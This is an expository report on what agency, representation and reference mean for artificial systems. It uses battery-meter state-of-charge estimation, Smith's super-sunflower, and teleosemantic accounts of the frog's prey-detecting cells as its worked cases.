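# Representational reference and the criteria for agency in artificial systems

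## What do "agent", "representation" and "reference" mean?

An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. People and animals are the usual examples, but engineers now also apply the word to software and robots. Writers disagree about what else agency requires. Some hold that a system is an autonomous agent only if it keeps its internal states connected to the things in the world they are about, and restores the connection when it fails. Others judge by patterns in the system's behavior alone, by whether it has states that function as beliefs and desires do, or by whether it sustains itself as a living thing does.

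Suppose a computer program runs a small shop. It orders stock, answers customers by email and keeps an inventory file. One morning the file contains the line "12 cans in stock", but the shelf is empty. The program promises a customer six cans and orders no more. On one description, an agent made a mistake by acting on a false belief about its stock. On another, a device wrote characters to a file, and people, who know what cans are and care how many there are, read the characters as a claim. People who favor different descriptions can agree on everything in the program's logs. They disagree about whether anything in the program was about the cans, and whether that matters for calling it an agent.

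The program in the shop is a language agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold running in a loop on a task. The language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text and usually train further to answer users. By itself, it only produces a continuation of the text it is given. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model. It supplies tools (such as an email account or a command that writes to a file), stores notes between steps, and feeds each result back to the model as more text. The inventory file belongs to the scaffold, but the sentence in it came from the model, so it is not obvious where a belief about the cans would be located. A robot controller, by contrast, turns readings from cameras, range finders and wheel sensors into motor commands many times a second, and it need not handle language at all.

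### Three definitions of an agent

The most permissive definition of "agent" comes from the best-known artificial intelligence textbook. In its chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot senses with cameras and acts with motors. A software agent receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by writing files, sending packets and displaying output on a screen.

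An agent function f: P* → A assigns an action to every history of input, where P* is the set of all possible input histories and A is the set of available actions. Russell and Norvig's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. The function specifies what the cleaner does given its input history, but not whether the program that implements it contains anything that stands for dirt.

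The shop program is an agent on this definition, but so is nearly everything else. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display a 4, though this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) proposes a definition to separate agents from other programs. It objects that the textbook definition makes every program an agent if an environment is whatever supplies input and receives output. It defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not meet this definition, because the cheques it prints do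 not normally change what it reads next, and it runs once and then lies idle until someone calls it again. A spell checker that corrects words while a person types might meet it.

A thermostat also meets the definition, as Franklin and Graesser concede ("Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes"), because a designer may have supplied the goals in an agent's "own agenda". Franklin and Graesser also say that an agent needs no one else to feed it input or to interpret and use its output. This condition is relevant to the dispute about the shop but doesn't settle it, because the program can use its own inventory file the next morning whether or not the file is, for the program, about anything.

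Philosophers usually require more of an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, any two things that affect each other are agents in a very broad sense, but the word normally means a being that can act intentionally. On what the encyclopedia calls the standard theory, a movement is an intentional action if states that make sense of it from the agent's point of view, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. "In the right way" excludes flukes, such as when a waiter's wish to drop a tray makes him so nervous that he drops it.

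On this theory, the shop program's promise of the cans was an action only if something in the program worked as a belief and something else as a desire or an intention. Most defenders of the theory take beliefs and desires to be representations, so for them whether the program is an agent depends on what it represents. Some opponents of the theory think that simple organisms act without representing anything. Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs to a system when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour, a view known as the intentional stance.

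### Three senses of "autonomous"

Engineers often call a system autonomous when it is unsupervised, meaning nobody watches or steers it from step to step. The shop program is autonomous in this sense if it runs for a month while the owner is away, even if the inventory is wrong the whole time.

Russell and Norvig mean something else by "autonomy". For them, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own percepts. An autonomous agent learns what it can to make up for what the designer left out or got wrong. Their example of an agent that lacks autonomy is the dung beetle, which plugs the entrance to its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. It lacks autonomy in this sense, even though nobody supervises it, because it does not correct itself.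 The essay *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* uses a related idea of autonomy, functioning "on its own" in a changing world, but ties it specifically to the work of keeping a state about the same thing as conditions change.

In moral philosophy, "autonomy" means self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* defines being autonomous as being moved by considerations and desires that belong to one's authentic self and do not simply come from outside. Harry Frankfurt thought persons are distinguished by their desires about desires, such as wanting to be moved by one wish and not by another. Michael Bratman focused on policies that settle which of a person's desires count as reasons and that the person can later re-examine.

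Self-correction does not imply self-government. A clerk may check every figure carefully while serving aims he has never examined. Similarly, if the shop program used a camera to check the shelf and correct its own inventory, that would still leave open whether selling cans was in any serious sense its own aim. The claim that autonomous agents must keep their states tied to the world concerns self-correction. In this sense, an autonomous agent pursues its goals without others continually correcting it.

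### Representation and error

Smoke in a forest means fire. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that it cannot be false. If the smoke came from a stage machine, it did not mean fire at all. Similarly, Colleen's spots mean measles only if she has measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning even when she does not have measles.

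Just as smoke accompanies fire, the needle of a working fuel gauge varies with the fuel level, because a float in the tank moves it. If the float sticks and the needle stays at half while the tank runs dry, the needle still means that the tank is half full, and the gauge is wrong. It can be wrong because, unlike smoke, it has the job of showing the fuel level and is failing to do it.

The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory on this difference. As Stich summarises it, something represents a condition if it indicates that condition and has the function of indicating it. Stich adds that an account of representation must plausibly explain misrepresentation, a requirement Dretske accepted. A representation is therefore an internal state that stands for something and can misrepresent it, so correlation alone is not enough.

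Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999), in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, say that an animal represents something only when it adds to what its senses deliver. A reflex that steers a creature towards light adds nothing, so it represents nothing. A chicken that sees a dark shape overhead and takes it for a hawk does add something, so it can be mistaken. Brinck and Gärdenfors call it a mistake when the resulting behaviour turns out to be bad for the animal. This test is harder to apply to a shop's program, because an empty shelf is bad for the owner and the customer, but it is hard to say what would be bad for the program.

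The next distinction, between cued and detached representations, is easier to apply to artificial systems. The chicken's representation of a hawk is cued, because something present prompts it. A rat's map of a maze is detached, because it stands for the food's location while the rat is somewhere else. If the line about the cans represents anything, it is also detached, because the program can consult it when no signal is coming from the shelf. Detached representations make planning possible, but they can also go out of date without anything in the system changing.

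Detached representations cannot guide action by themselves either. In Brinck and Gärdenfors's example, knowing that Liz Taylor has a dental appointment at noon on the 1st of April is no use unless you also know that you are Liz Taylor and that today is the 1st. The shop program likewise needs the number of cans for this particular shop today.

### Reference

Reference is the relation between a representation and the thing it is about, called the referent. Whether a representation refers to something is separate from whether it is accurate. The encyclopedia's article on causal theories illustrates this with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph resembles both sisters equally and may not look much like either, but it is still a picture of Judy because she played the right part in producing it.

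A state can be wrong only if it refers to something. Suppose the shop program read a delivery note listing twelve cans and entered them in the inventory, but the driver never unloaded them. The inventory line is false if it refers to the cans on the shelf, but if it refers to what the delivery note listed, it is true and the program made no mistake.

The delivery note is proximal, meaning near to the system in the chain of causes, and the cans are distal, meaning further out. Nearly every state of nearly every system could be taken to be about something proximal or something distal. When someone sees a dog, light from the dog makes a pattern on the retina, and the pattern leads to activity in the brain. Why should the activity be about the dog and not the pattern? The essay on reference maintenance discusses the same puzzle using a laptop's battery meter that reads 84%. The reading means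 that the function that draws the text received the number 84, that the battery system calculated 84, and, furthest out, that the battery holds about 84% of its charge. The link to the charge can break in more ways than the link to the calculation, because it depends on more machinery working.

How often a system errs therefore depends on what its states are taken to refer to. If the referent is close enough to the system, the system is hardly ever wrong, but only because its states represent almost nothing beyond itself. A related puzzle is how broad the referent should be. If a fox in bad light triggers the state that dogs usually trigger, that state may mean "dog" and be false, or mean "dog or fox" and be true. Theories of content are attempts to settle such questions on principle.

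Reference can be derived or original. A thing has derived reference when it gets its reference from its designers or users. For example, "%" means percent and a red octagon means stop by convention. Thoughts seem to refer without any such convention. A state's reference is original when it comes from the system's own workings or history. The inventory line has at least derived reference, since it is in English and English speakers use "cans" to refer to cans. The dispute is over whether any state of the program also has original reference. Pointing out that a program is only a machine does not settle this, because the causal theories in the encyclopedia assume that a purely physical system can have underived content, whether it is a brain or a thinking robot or computer.

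### Direction of fit

Suppose the owner has told the program to keep twelve cans on the shelf. The program now stores the number twelve in two places, as a count and as a target. If the shelf is empty, the count is wrong and the program should correct it. The target isn't wrong, and the program should order cans so that the shelf matches it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. We should change our beliefs to fit the world, whereas we try to change the world to fit our desires. The number is the same in both places, so the difference must lie in how the program uses it.

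A badly built program could confuse the count with the target and enter twelve as the count because the owner wants twelve. Russell and Norvig guard against this kind of mistake by defining success by the state of the environment rather than the agent's opinion of it, since otherwise an agent could score perfectly by deluding itself. Reference matters for desire too, because filling the shelf meets the target only if the target is for that shelf.

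### Five test cases

This report uses five systems to compare the accounts of agency. The simplest is a thermostat. Its metal strip bends as it warms and, at a certain point, switches off the heating, which lets the strip cool again. One could say the thermostat's state is about the temperature of the room, or only about the temperature of the strip.

The laptop battery meter does far more to get its reading right. It uses several measurements of current, the time of each measurement, and a reference point from the last full charge. Its designers also allowed for drift and noise. But it does almost nothing with the result except display it.

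The chatbot is a language model that answers users and has no tools. During a conversation it receives and produces only text, even when it writes about cans, dogs or the weather. The language agent with tools is the program in the shop. It can read files, send messages and place orders, and it can look for evidence about the shelf if its tools allow it and something prompts it to.

The mobile robot is a wheeled machine that carries supplies around a building. It chooses its route using a map and an estimate of its position on that map. Its wheels slip a little on every floor, so the estimate drifts from the robot's true position unless something corrects it.

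## How does a system keep an internal state about the same thing as conditions change?

The mobile robot's position estimate drifts because its wheels slip, and it must be corrected. Most systems that represent something at a distance have the same problem. They can use only what reaches them, such as a count of wheel turns or a voltage, and this becomes a less reliable guide to what they represent as parts age, temperatures change and signals drop out. A laptop's battery meter has a version of this problem that is simple enough to calculate.

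### From the screen to the battery

The essay on reference maintenance ranks the meanings of the laptop meter's 84% reading from local to distal and treats them as compatible. When the laptop works properly, all of them hold at the same time because stable mechanisms link each to the next.

The essay calls the local meanings more robust by default because fewer things can break them. The link between the displayed percentage and the battery's charge depends on a current sensor, a clock, a stored figure for the battery's capacity and the chemistry of the cells. A fault in any of these can leave the screen showing 84% when the battery is nearly empty.

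The essay also gives an example that involves no designer. Orange leaves on a tree indicate that the leaves contain less chlorophyll than usual, that the days have been shorter and colder for a while, and that autumn has begun. The later items depend on conditions across a larger region. If a drought turns the leaves early, their colour still indicates a loss of chlorophyll but no longer indicates autumn. Devices also depend on large-scale conditions that people usually don't think about, and the essay mentions gravity, the surrounding magnetic field and working GPS satellites.

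Extra machinery can still make a distal meaning robust. It compensates for whatever would weaken the link between the reading and the distant thing, so the reading continues to indicate that same thing. The essay calls this reference maintenance and holds that a system must do it to be autonomous. For the laptop's owner, the benefit is only a rough idea of when the machine will shut down.

### Counting the charge

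No sensor reads a battery's charge directly. One common method, coulomb counting, starts from a known charge and keeps a running total of the current that flows in and out. Movassagh, Raihan and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Look at Coulomb Counting Approach for State of Charge Estimation*, give the rule as

SOC(k) = SOC(k − 1) + Δ · i(k) / (3600 · C)

Here SOC is the state of charge as a fraction of full, and k numbers the measurements, which are Δ seconds apart. The current i(k) is in amperes and is negative while the battery discharges. C is the capacity in ampere-hours, and the 3600 converts hours to seconds. If a laptop draws 1 ampere from a 4,000 milliampere-hour (mAh) battery, the rule subtracts about 0.007 percentage points every second, or 25 points in an hour.

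Each count starts from the last one, so errors carry forward. If a sensor misses 20 milliamperes (mA) of the current flowing out, the count misses 20 × 24 = 480 mAh in 24 hours, which is 12% of 4,000 mAh. If a laptop goes to sleep at 84% and draws 20 mA for a day while the sensor reads zero, its meter will still show 84% when it wakes, but its battery will be at 72%. (The figures here and in the correction below are round numbers for illustration.) Movassagh and colleagues show that such errors grow without limit as measurements accumulate, until the estimate is worthless.

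Other errors stay within bounds. Suppose the battery has aged and holds only 3,600 mAh, but the program still uses 4,000. A full discharge then lowers the count by only 90 percentage points, so the laptop shuts down while the screen still shows 10%. That is a bad error, but it does not grow from week to week if the count restarts at every full charge. Movassagh and colleagues show that errors about capacity reach their worst value within a single cycle of charging and discharging.

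A fuel gauge can give the right percentage of charge even when its current sensor is wrong. Analog Devices' *How does current sense measurement error affect fuel gauging error?* distinguishes a gain error, which scales every reading, from an offset error, which adds a fixed amount. Some of the company's gauges can measure a battery's capacity by adding up the current it takes to go from empty to full. If the sensor in such a gauge reads 10% high, the gauge counts 4,400 mAh for a battery that holds 4,000. When half the charge has flowed out, it counts 2,200, which is still half of 4,400. The current reading, which concerns the more local matter, is wrong, but the charge percentage is right. The essay's claim is only that its two rankings roughly line up, and a good design has reversed them here.

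### Correcting the count

The meter's other source of information is voltage, which falls as the battery empties. A program can look up the charge that goes with a measured voltage, after allowing for the drop that the current causes inside the cells. This estimate does not accumulate errors, because each one is independent of earlier ones, but it can be rough. Where the voltage rises by 10 millivolts for every percentage point of charge, a 10-millivolt error shifts the estimate by one point. The same error shifts it by ten points where the voltage rises by only 1 millivolt per point. Orion BMS's *State of Charge Drift* describes a battery system that corrects its count from several voltage points, typically near the top and bottom of the range.

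Now let the meter's count run for twelve hours after a full charge. If 20 mA is a typical error for the sensor, the count's typical error has grown to 6 points. The count gives 84%, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical size of the error) of 6. The voltage gives 76%, with a standard deviation of 4. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for combining such estimates, weights each one according to its reliability. The weight on the voltage estimate is the gain, K. It equals the count's variance, which is the square of its standard deviation, divided by the sum of the two variances:

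K = 6² / (6² + 4²) = 36 / (36 + 16) ≈ 0.69

The new estimate lies that fraction of the way from the count to the voltage estimate:

84 + 0.69 × (76 − 84) ≈ 78.5

The combined estimate has a variance of (1 − 0.69) × 36, or about 11, so its standard deviation is about 3.3. That is smaller than either source's alone, provided that their errors are independent. The gain depends on how far the count has had time to drift. Soon after a full charge, when the count's standard deviation might be 1, the gain would be 1/17, and the same voltage estimate would move the reading by only half a point.

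### What the correction holds fixed

The correction revises only the estimate of the charge and that estimate's standard deviation. It does not change the capacity figure, the table that converts voltage into charge, or the designer's figures for how fast the count drifts and how large the voltage estimate's typical error is. Movassagh and colleagues point out that Kalman filters and their relatives assume a perfect model of the battery and of the statistics of its errors, and they list ten ways in which practice violates this assumption. The designer's figures for error matter as much as the table does. If the designer guesses the count's error too small, the filter gives the voltage almost no weight, and if the guess is too large, the estimates vary so much that the filter is of little use.

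Repeating the measurement does not expose a mistake in the model. If the battery holds 72% but an out-of-date table always converts its voltage to 76%, a second voltage reading moves the estimate from 78.5% to about 77.5% and shrinks the standard deviation to 2.6. Further readings move the estimate towards 76%, never to 72%, and the stated error towards zero, because the arithmetic treats each reading as fresh evidence even though they all share the same error.

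The correction also relies on the voltage reading coming from the right battery. If a technician connects the voltage lead to a neighbouring battery by mistake, the calculation runs as before, but the result combines information about two batteries.

Someone who can falsify the voltage reading can exploit this correction, but a large falsification is easy to catch. Suppose the count stands at 30% and the false voltage corresponds to 95%. With the same gain as before, the correction would raise the meter's estimate to 75%. But by the meter's own figures, the two estimates should typically differ by about 7 points (the square root of 52), and a gap of 65 points is about nine times that. A designer can have the meter reject any voltage reading that differs this much from the count.

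A patient attacker stays within the limit. The battery starts at 80% and loses 5 points an hour, while the false sensor keeps supplying the voltage of a battery at 80%. The meter makes one correction an hour with a gain of 0.69, and each correction restores most of what the count has subtracted. The reading soon settles at about 78%. At every check, the two estimates differ by about 7 points, which is what the model predicts for an accurate sensor. After sixteen hours the battery is empty and the meter still shows 78%. With an accurate current sensor, the count alone would have reached zero on time, so the correction causes the error. Only the shutdown exposes the false signal, and a meter could use that evidence only if it recorded its reading at shutdown.

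### The middle distance

An internal state needs correcting only if it can fail to match what it refers to. In *On the Origin of Objects*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith builds his theory of representation on this gap between a state and its referent. He calls the region between rigid causal connection and no connection the middle distance. Keer (2019), in *The middle distance*, takes three examples of it from Smith's long and difficult book.

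One of Smith's examples is an imaginary plant, the super-sunflower, which grows among California redwoods. The ordinary sunflower of legend turns to follow the sun, stops or droops when a tree blocks the light, and then needs time to find the sun again. The super-sunflower keeps turning at about a quarter of a degree a minute while the light is blocked. After an hour without sunlight, it has turned 15 degrees, as far as the sun has moved. Smith calls this "non-effective tracking", using "effective" to describe what works through direct causes. He considers it the forerunner of semantics.

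The separation makes error possible. Toribio (1999), reviewing Smith's book in *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux*, explains that nothing guarantees that the plant's own mechanism will match the sun's motion. A flower that turned at a fifth of a degree a minute would be three degrees behind after an hour. Toribio also stresses that only the flower can adjust to keep the two aligned, because the sun's motion doesn't depend on what the flower does.

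Smith takes his other two examples from computing. When a machine sends or stores a 32-bit word, it can add a six-bit check code that gives the number of ones in the word, say 19. Later it counts the ones again. If a cosmic ray has flipped a bit in the word, the count is 18 or 20 instead of 19. This check works only if the code stays the same when the word changes. A code that changed at random would be useless, and so would one that automatically changed with the word, because the two would always match. Even a code that stays the same misses some errors. If one bit flips from one to zero and another from zero to one, the count is still 19. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the word or the code has changed.

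A file cache is a nearby copy of data from a slower store. It is useful only if it resembles the original, but checking the original at every request would make it just as slow. A cache saves time by skipping some of those checks, so it can be out of date. The shop program's inventory file can differ from the actual stock for much the same reason.

Smith contrasts these cases with two imaginary worlds. One consists entirely of interlocking gears that never slip, so the position of any gear fixes the position of every other. One could say that each gear represents all the rest, but no gear could ever misrepresent another or move before it does. In the other world, particles drift through a void and never interact, so their states match only by luck. Our world has what Smith calls "flex or slop": most things can move without disturbing most others. That is why working with representations takes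 little effort. A program can move the record of twelve cans from one line of a file to another while the cans stay where they are. The thermostat is close to the world of gears. Its strip bends so directly with the temperature that Keer thinks talk of representation adds nothing to the physics.

Smith states the idea more generally in *Rehabilitating Representation*, which Downes (2009) quotes at length in *Notes on Brian Cantwell Smith, Rehabilitating Representation*. A representational system uses what is local and has effects so that it can behave appropriately towards what is distal. A clock is one of Smith's examples. A clockmaker can control the position of the hands, but the fact that it is three o'clock does not push them to three. The hands stay in step with the time because time passes for the clock as it does for everything else.

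Downes objects that "appropriately" already implies a goal. He thinks that one thing represents another only when a third party interprets it that way, and points out that a coiled spring cannot misrepresent what would uncoil it. He also doubts that the clock is as disconnected as Smith supposes, since its maker built it to match the time, and building is a causal process. The objection is strong against the clock, because an ordinary clock cannot detect that it is slow. The super-sunflower and the battery meter are harder to dismiss, because both adjust when a new signal conflicts with their current state, whether or not anybody is watching. Downes could still reply that such an adjustment is a correction only if someone interprets it as one.

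*Representation and “reliable presence”* raises a different objection to all theories that base representation on separation, or "decoupling". It argues that the notion is ambiguous in several ways and that such theories revise the ordinary notion of representation too much. Smith's own examples support the charge of ambiguity. The super-sunflower loses its signal altogether, the cache could consult the original at any moment but mostly does not, and the check code may sit right beside the word it describes. A person looking steadily at a dog illustrates the worry about revision, since the person seems to represent the dog without ever losing contact with it. The essay recommends teleological accounts, such as Dretske's, which explain representation by function.

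### Why tracking the sun is not yet referring to it

Smith thinks his three examples fall short of reference to an object. In a passage Keer quotes in a discussion of her post, he says that such systems compensate for the separation but do not yet exploit it. Keer admits that she finds this opaque and that Smith gives no more concrete examples at this point. One of her readers offers one. Someone sees fish in a stream, leaves to fetch bait, a rod and a net, tells a friend to get the frying pan ready, and comes back to catch the fish. The plan makes sense only if the fish are still there while nobody is looking at them, and if the fish caught are the ones the angler saw. David Chapman, another commenter, agrees with the example and adds that an object must remain the same object over time.

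The super-sunflower does nothing like this. If a bright lamp came out from behind the tree in place of the sun, the flower would turn to the lamp in the same way. The plant would not register the change of object, because its state is only a direction and a rate of turning. The check code and the cached file do even less, since they sit idle until a program reads or replaces them.

On Smith's view, as Toribio presents it, a system comes to treat part of the world as one thing by keeping its reference to that part stable while its contact with it comes and goes. This process also distinguishes the system as a subject, because over time the system becomes the sum of what it has to compensate for. Reference is therefore something the system achieves, and it is never completely stable.

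The essay on reference maintenance reaches a similar idea by a different argument. It claims that the work of maintaining a reference partly determines what the referent is and where its boundaries lie. For example, an application note from the chipmaker Renesas defines a cell as full when its voltage and charging current reach values specified by the manufacturer, and as empty when its open-circuit voltage equals a specified cut-off. Other thresholds were possible, so "84% of full" refers to a quantity whose limits people chose, even though the charge in a battery exists whether or not anyone measures it.

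Toribio doubts that Smith's larger theory succeeds. Smith wants to explain how the division between subjects and objects arises without assuming it, yet he starts with one region of the world that tracks another. To Toribio, this looks like the same division under new names, though she allows that key parts of his account of knowledge may survive. An engineer who already assumes that batteries and meters exist can use the idea of the middle distance without settling this metaphysical question.

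### The working parts of reference maintenance

The battery meter and Smith's examples suggest that maintaining reference requires five things. A system needs a signal from the referent at least some of the time, and a way to continue when that signal stops or is too poor to use. It has to detect when its state no longer matches the referent, and then correct the state. There must also be a standard for whether a state is right or wrong.

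| System | Signal | Carrying on without it | Detecting error | Correcting | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery meter | Voltage and current readings | Running count from the last known charge | Gap between the count and the voltage estimate | Weighted adjustment, restart at full charge | The battery's actual charge |
| Super-sunflower | Sunlight | Turning at a quarter of a degree a minute | Angle of the returning light | Turning towards the light | Facing the sun |
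| Check code | The word at the time of storage | The stored count of ones | A new count that does not match | None | The word as first stored |
| File cache | Data from the original store | The stored copy | Comparison with the original | Fetching the data again | The original's current contents |

The check code shows that a system can detect errors without being able to correct them. When the counts differ, another part of the machine has to obtain the word again or stop. Detection requires two values that can differ, and the battery meter's count provides one because it can continue without new voltage readings. The count therefore does more than fill the gaps between good readings. A meter that only displayed the latest voltage estimate would have nothing to compare it with, and even the crude attack would succeed.

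Opening the laptop's case would not reveal the standard. The essay notes that the meter's designers had the actual charge in mind, but claims that the compensating mechanisms imply a standard by themselves. These mechanisms all work to keep the meter's state about the same thing, and a meter that is broken or spoofed fails to do this. Evolved systems can therefore have a standard even though nobody designed them.

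The slow attack on the voltage sensor makes this claim harder to accept as it stands. For most of those sixteen hours, the machinery kept the reading close to what the false sensor supplied, while the battery's actual charge fell steadily away from both. An observer who considered only what the machinery kept stable during that time could conclude that the reading was about the sensor's output and that the reading was nearly correct. Saying that it was wrong about the battery requires looking beyond those hours, to what the designers wanted or how the meter works when nobody is tampering with it.

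## What decides which thing an internal state refers to?

During the slow attack, the battery meter's reading matched the false sensor far better than it matched the battery, yet most people would call it a wrong reading of the battery. A theory of content has to explain why that description is better without assuming that somebody already reads the meter as a battery gauge.

### Why correlation is not enough

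One measure of how closely two things match is their mutual information, the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of values x and y, and p stands for probability. Swapping X and Y doesn't change the result. A street map and its town therefore carry the same amount of information about each other, even though the map represents the town and not the reverse.

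Correlation also fails to pick out one link in a chain of causes. The usual example in philosophy is a frog. Certain cells in its retina fire when a small dark shape moves across its field of view, and the frog then shoots its tongue at that spot. Suppose, with invented figures, that of every 100 firings, 99 follow a dark patch crossing the retina, 95 follow a small dark object moving in front of the frog, and 80 follow a fly. The firings correlate best with the patch. As with "dog or fox", they also correlate at least as well with "a fly or a pellet" as with "a fly". Extending the list far enough would include everything that ever sets off the cells.

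Some theorists still use correlation to explain reference. According to *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Marius Usher proposed that a state represents whatever it carries the most mutual information about, given a further condition. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea points out that a brain state usually correlates best with the brain states next to it. Animals also rely on weak correlations. A sound that is only weakly correlated with a predator's presence may matter more to an animal than anything else it hears.

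### Functions from learning and from use

Teleological theories add function to the correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on these theories, what a representation represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. A thing's function is usually what natural selection, or a similar process, favoured it for doing.

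Dretske, who held that a representation has the function of indicating something, showed how learning could supply that function. Suppose there is a peanut to an animal's right whenever a light comes on. The animal reaches right, gets the peanut, and after a few rewards reaches right whenever it sees the light. The light produces an internal state that has come to control the reach because it indicated where the peanut was. The state therefore has the function of indicating the peanut's place, and it misrepresents if the light later comes on with no peanut there. Dretske called the correlation between the state and the peanut's place a "structuring cause" because it explains why the state controls the reach, whereas the light explains why the animal reaches at that moment.

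The main weakness of this account is its narrow scope. Dretske allowed that natural selection could also give a state the function of indicating something, but he denied that the state's content would then explain behaviour. The frog did not learn its tongue strike, so the content of its cells would not help explain it. Shea thinks this is a mistake. He adds that Dretske's account works well only where one internal state controls one response, whereas in a brain many states combine to produce behaviour.

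Ruth Millikan starts from whatever uses the representation, which she calls its consumer. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the dance guides how far and in which direction other bees fly. Suppose that two seconds of vertical waggling sends them 400 metres towards the sun. When such flights helped past hives survive, they did so because there was nectar at that place. The dance therefore means that there is nectar 400 metres away towards the sun, and it is false if there is none. These successes can be rare, just as fertilising eggs is the function of sperm even though most sperm never do it.

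Millikan carries this emphasis on use far enough to argue that whatever a sign indicates as a natural sign "drops out as entirely irrelevant" once we know how its consumer takes it (quoted in *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology*).

Consumers are easy to find in a hive but much harder to find in a brain, where signals run forwards, backwards and sideways between regions. Treating each layer of processing as the consumer of the layer before it doesn't solve the problem, because the outputs that are supposed to fix content would themselves be representations whose content needs fixing. Evolutionary history also does little to settle the content of states that an animal acquires through general-purpose learning. Shea's example is someone who learns to recognise a loon's song. The new state might be for tracking loons, one particular loon, or a pattern of sound, and the learning mechanism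 evolved to find patterns of every sort, so its evolved function doesn't settle which.

Jerry Fodor wanted a theory of reference that did not appeal to history. Dogs trigger a person's "dog" state, and so do some foxes in bad light. Fodor proposed that foxes trigger the state only because dogs do, a relation he called asymmetric dependence. If dogs stopped triggering the state, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still trigger it even if foxes did not. On this account, the state is about dogs because its other triggers depend on them in this one-way manner. Critics ask what makes the dependence run in that direction. The natural answer is that the state is for recognising dogs, but that assumes what Fodor set out to explain.

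### Content as what explains success

Shea draws on both Dretske and Millikan, but his account does not require consumers. He starts with task functions, his term for outcomes that a system produces robustly and for a reason. An outcome is robust if the system produces it from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. The reason may be that the outcome helped the system's ancestors in evolution, that the system learned from feedback to produce it, or that the outcome has helped the organism stay alive. Deliberate design can also give a system a task function, but designers already have thoughts with content, so design cannot explain where content first comes from.

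An internal state then represents a condition if its correlation with that condition plays an "unmediated" part in explaining how the system performs its task functions. The part is mediated if the explanation needs a further correlation to work.

Shea illustrates this with a machine that moves along a line and recharges at a power source. Suppose the source is at position 10. The machine stores 10 as its target, and a register holds its current position, say 4. It subtracts its position from the target, and the difference, 6, drives the wheels. When the difference reaches zero, the machine stops and recharges. If a fault makes the register read 2 too high, the machine stops at position 8 and gets no power. The register's error explains this failure, just as a correct reading explains why the machine succeeds at other times.

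If the light also got brighter along the line, the register would correlate with brightness as well as position. Shea's test for such cases is to ask which correlation, if it became tighter, would most increase the machine's success. He regards the test as fallible evidence, not as a definition. A tighter correlation with position would help directly, while a tighter correlation with brightness would help only as far as brightness continued to correlate with position, so position is the better candidate.

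One drawback of tying content to success is that it can rule out apparent errors. Christopher Peacocke imagined a creature that always takes a predator 30 feet away to be 20 feet away, runs faster as a result, and so survives more often. On Shea's and Millikan's theories, if the creature's internal state has no other use, it means "30 feet" and the creature makes no mistake. Shea replies that the story seems to involve an error only because readers assume the state has a second use, such as aiming a stone, which would fix its content separately. Mendelovici considers it a serious problem that theories of this general kind cannot allow clean cases of reliable misrepresentation.

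Rupert (2021), in a commentary also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects to Shea's emphasis on success as a starting point. People who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list furniture. Psychologists explain this with representations, yet writing "lamp" is neither a success nor a failure. Rupert thinks cognitive science aims to explain patterns in behaviour, whether or not anyone would call them successful, but he allows that much of Shea's framework could survive without the emphasis on success.

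### What the frog's cells are about

These theories disagree about what the frog's cells represent, and so about whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Karen Neander, who defends a causal version of teleosemantics, ties content to what an animal can tell apart. On her view, as Collier states it in *Seeing Past Causes*, a state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F.

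| View | What the firing means | A strike at a pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest correlation | A dark patch on the retina | No error |
| Neander | A small dark moving thing | No error |
| Millikan | Frog food | Error |
| Shea | A fly, or a flying nutritious thing | Error |

Fodor argued that natural selection could not determine whether a frog's internal state refers to flies or to small dark things. If every small dark thing that ancestral frogs caught was a fly, then selection for catching either one produced the same frogs. Shea replies that selection is a causal process. Frogs survived because what they swallowed nourished them, and its being small and dark contributed nothing to that. For a related reason, the state does not refer to the patch on the frog's retina. The patch's link to the neural firing explains how the frog got fed only if we add that such patches usually come from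 flies, so the patch's role in the explanation is indirect.

"Food" would be too broad on Shea's account, because frogs catch other prey with other mechanisms, whose success depends on different correlations. But he cannot choose between "fly" and "flying nutritious thing", and accepts that the content is indeterminate between them. Bergman, in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, thinks teleosemanticists can accept that such indeterminacy is real, and compares it to the vagueness of ordinary words.

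Neander's example is the toad, whose prey-catching cells respond to moving worm-shaped things. She says the cells represent things of that kind, which fits their responses better than "toad food" does, because they don't respond to food that looks different. Shea answers that we can ask how a toad recognises its prey only if what it represents can differ from the features it uses to detect it. He also thinks Neander's view explains failure badly. A toad that moves to a place full of small dark things that aren't food will do poorly, even though on her view its cells represent correctly every time.

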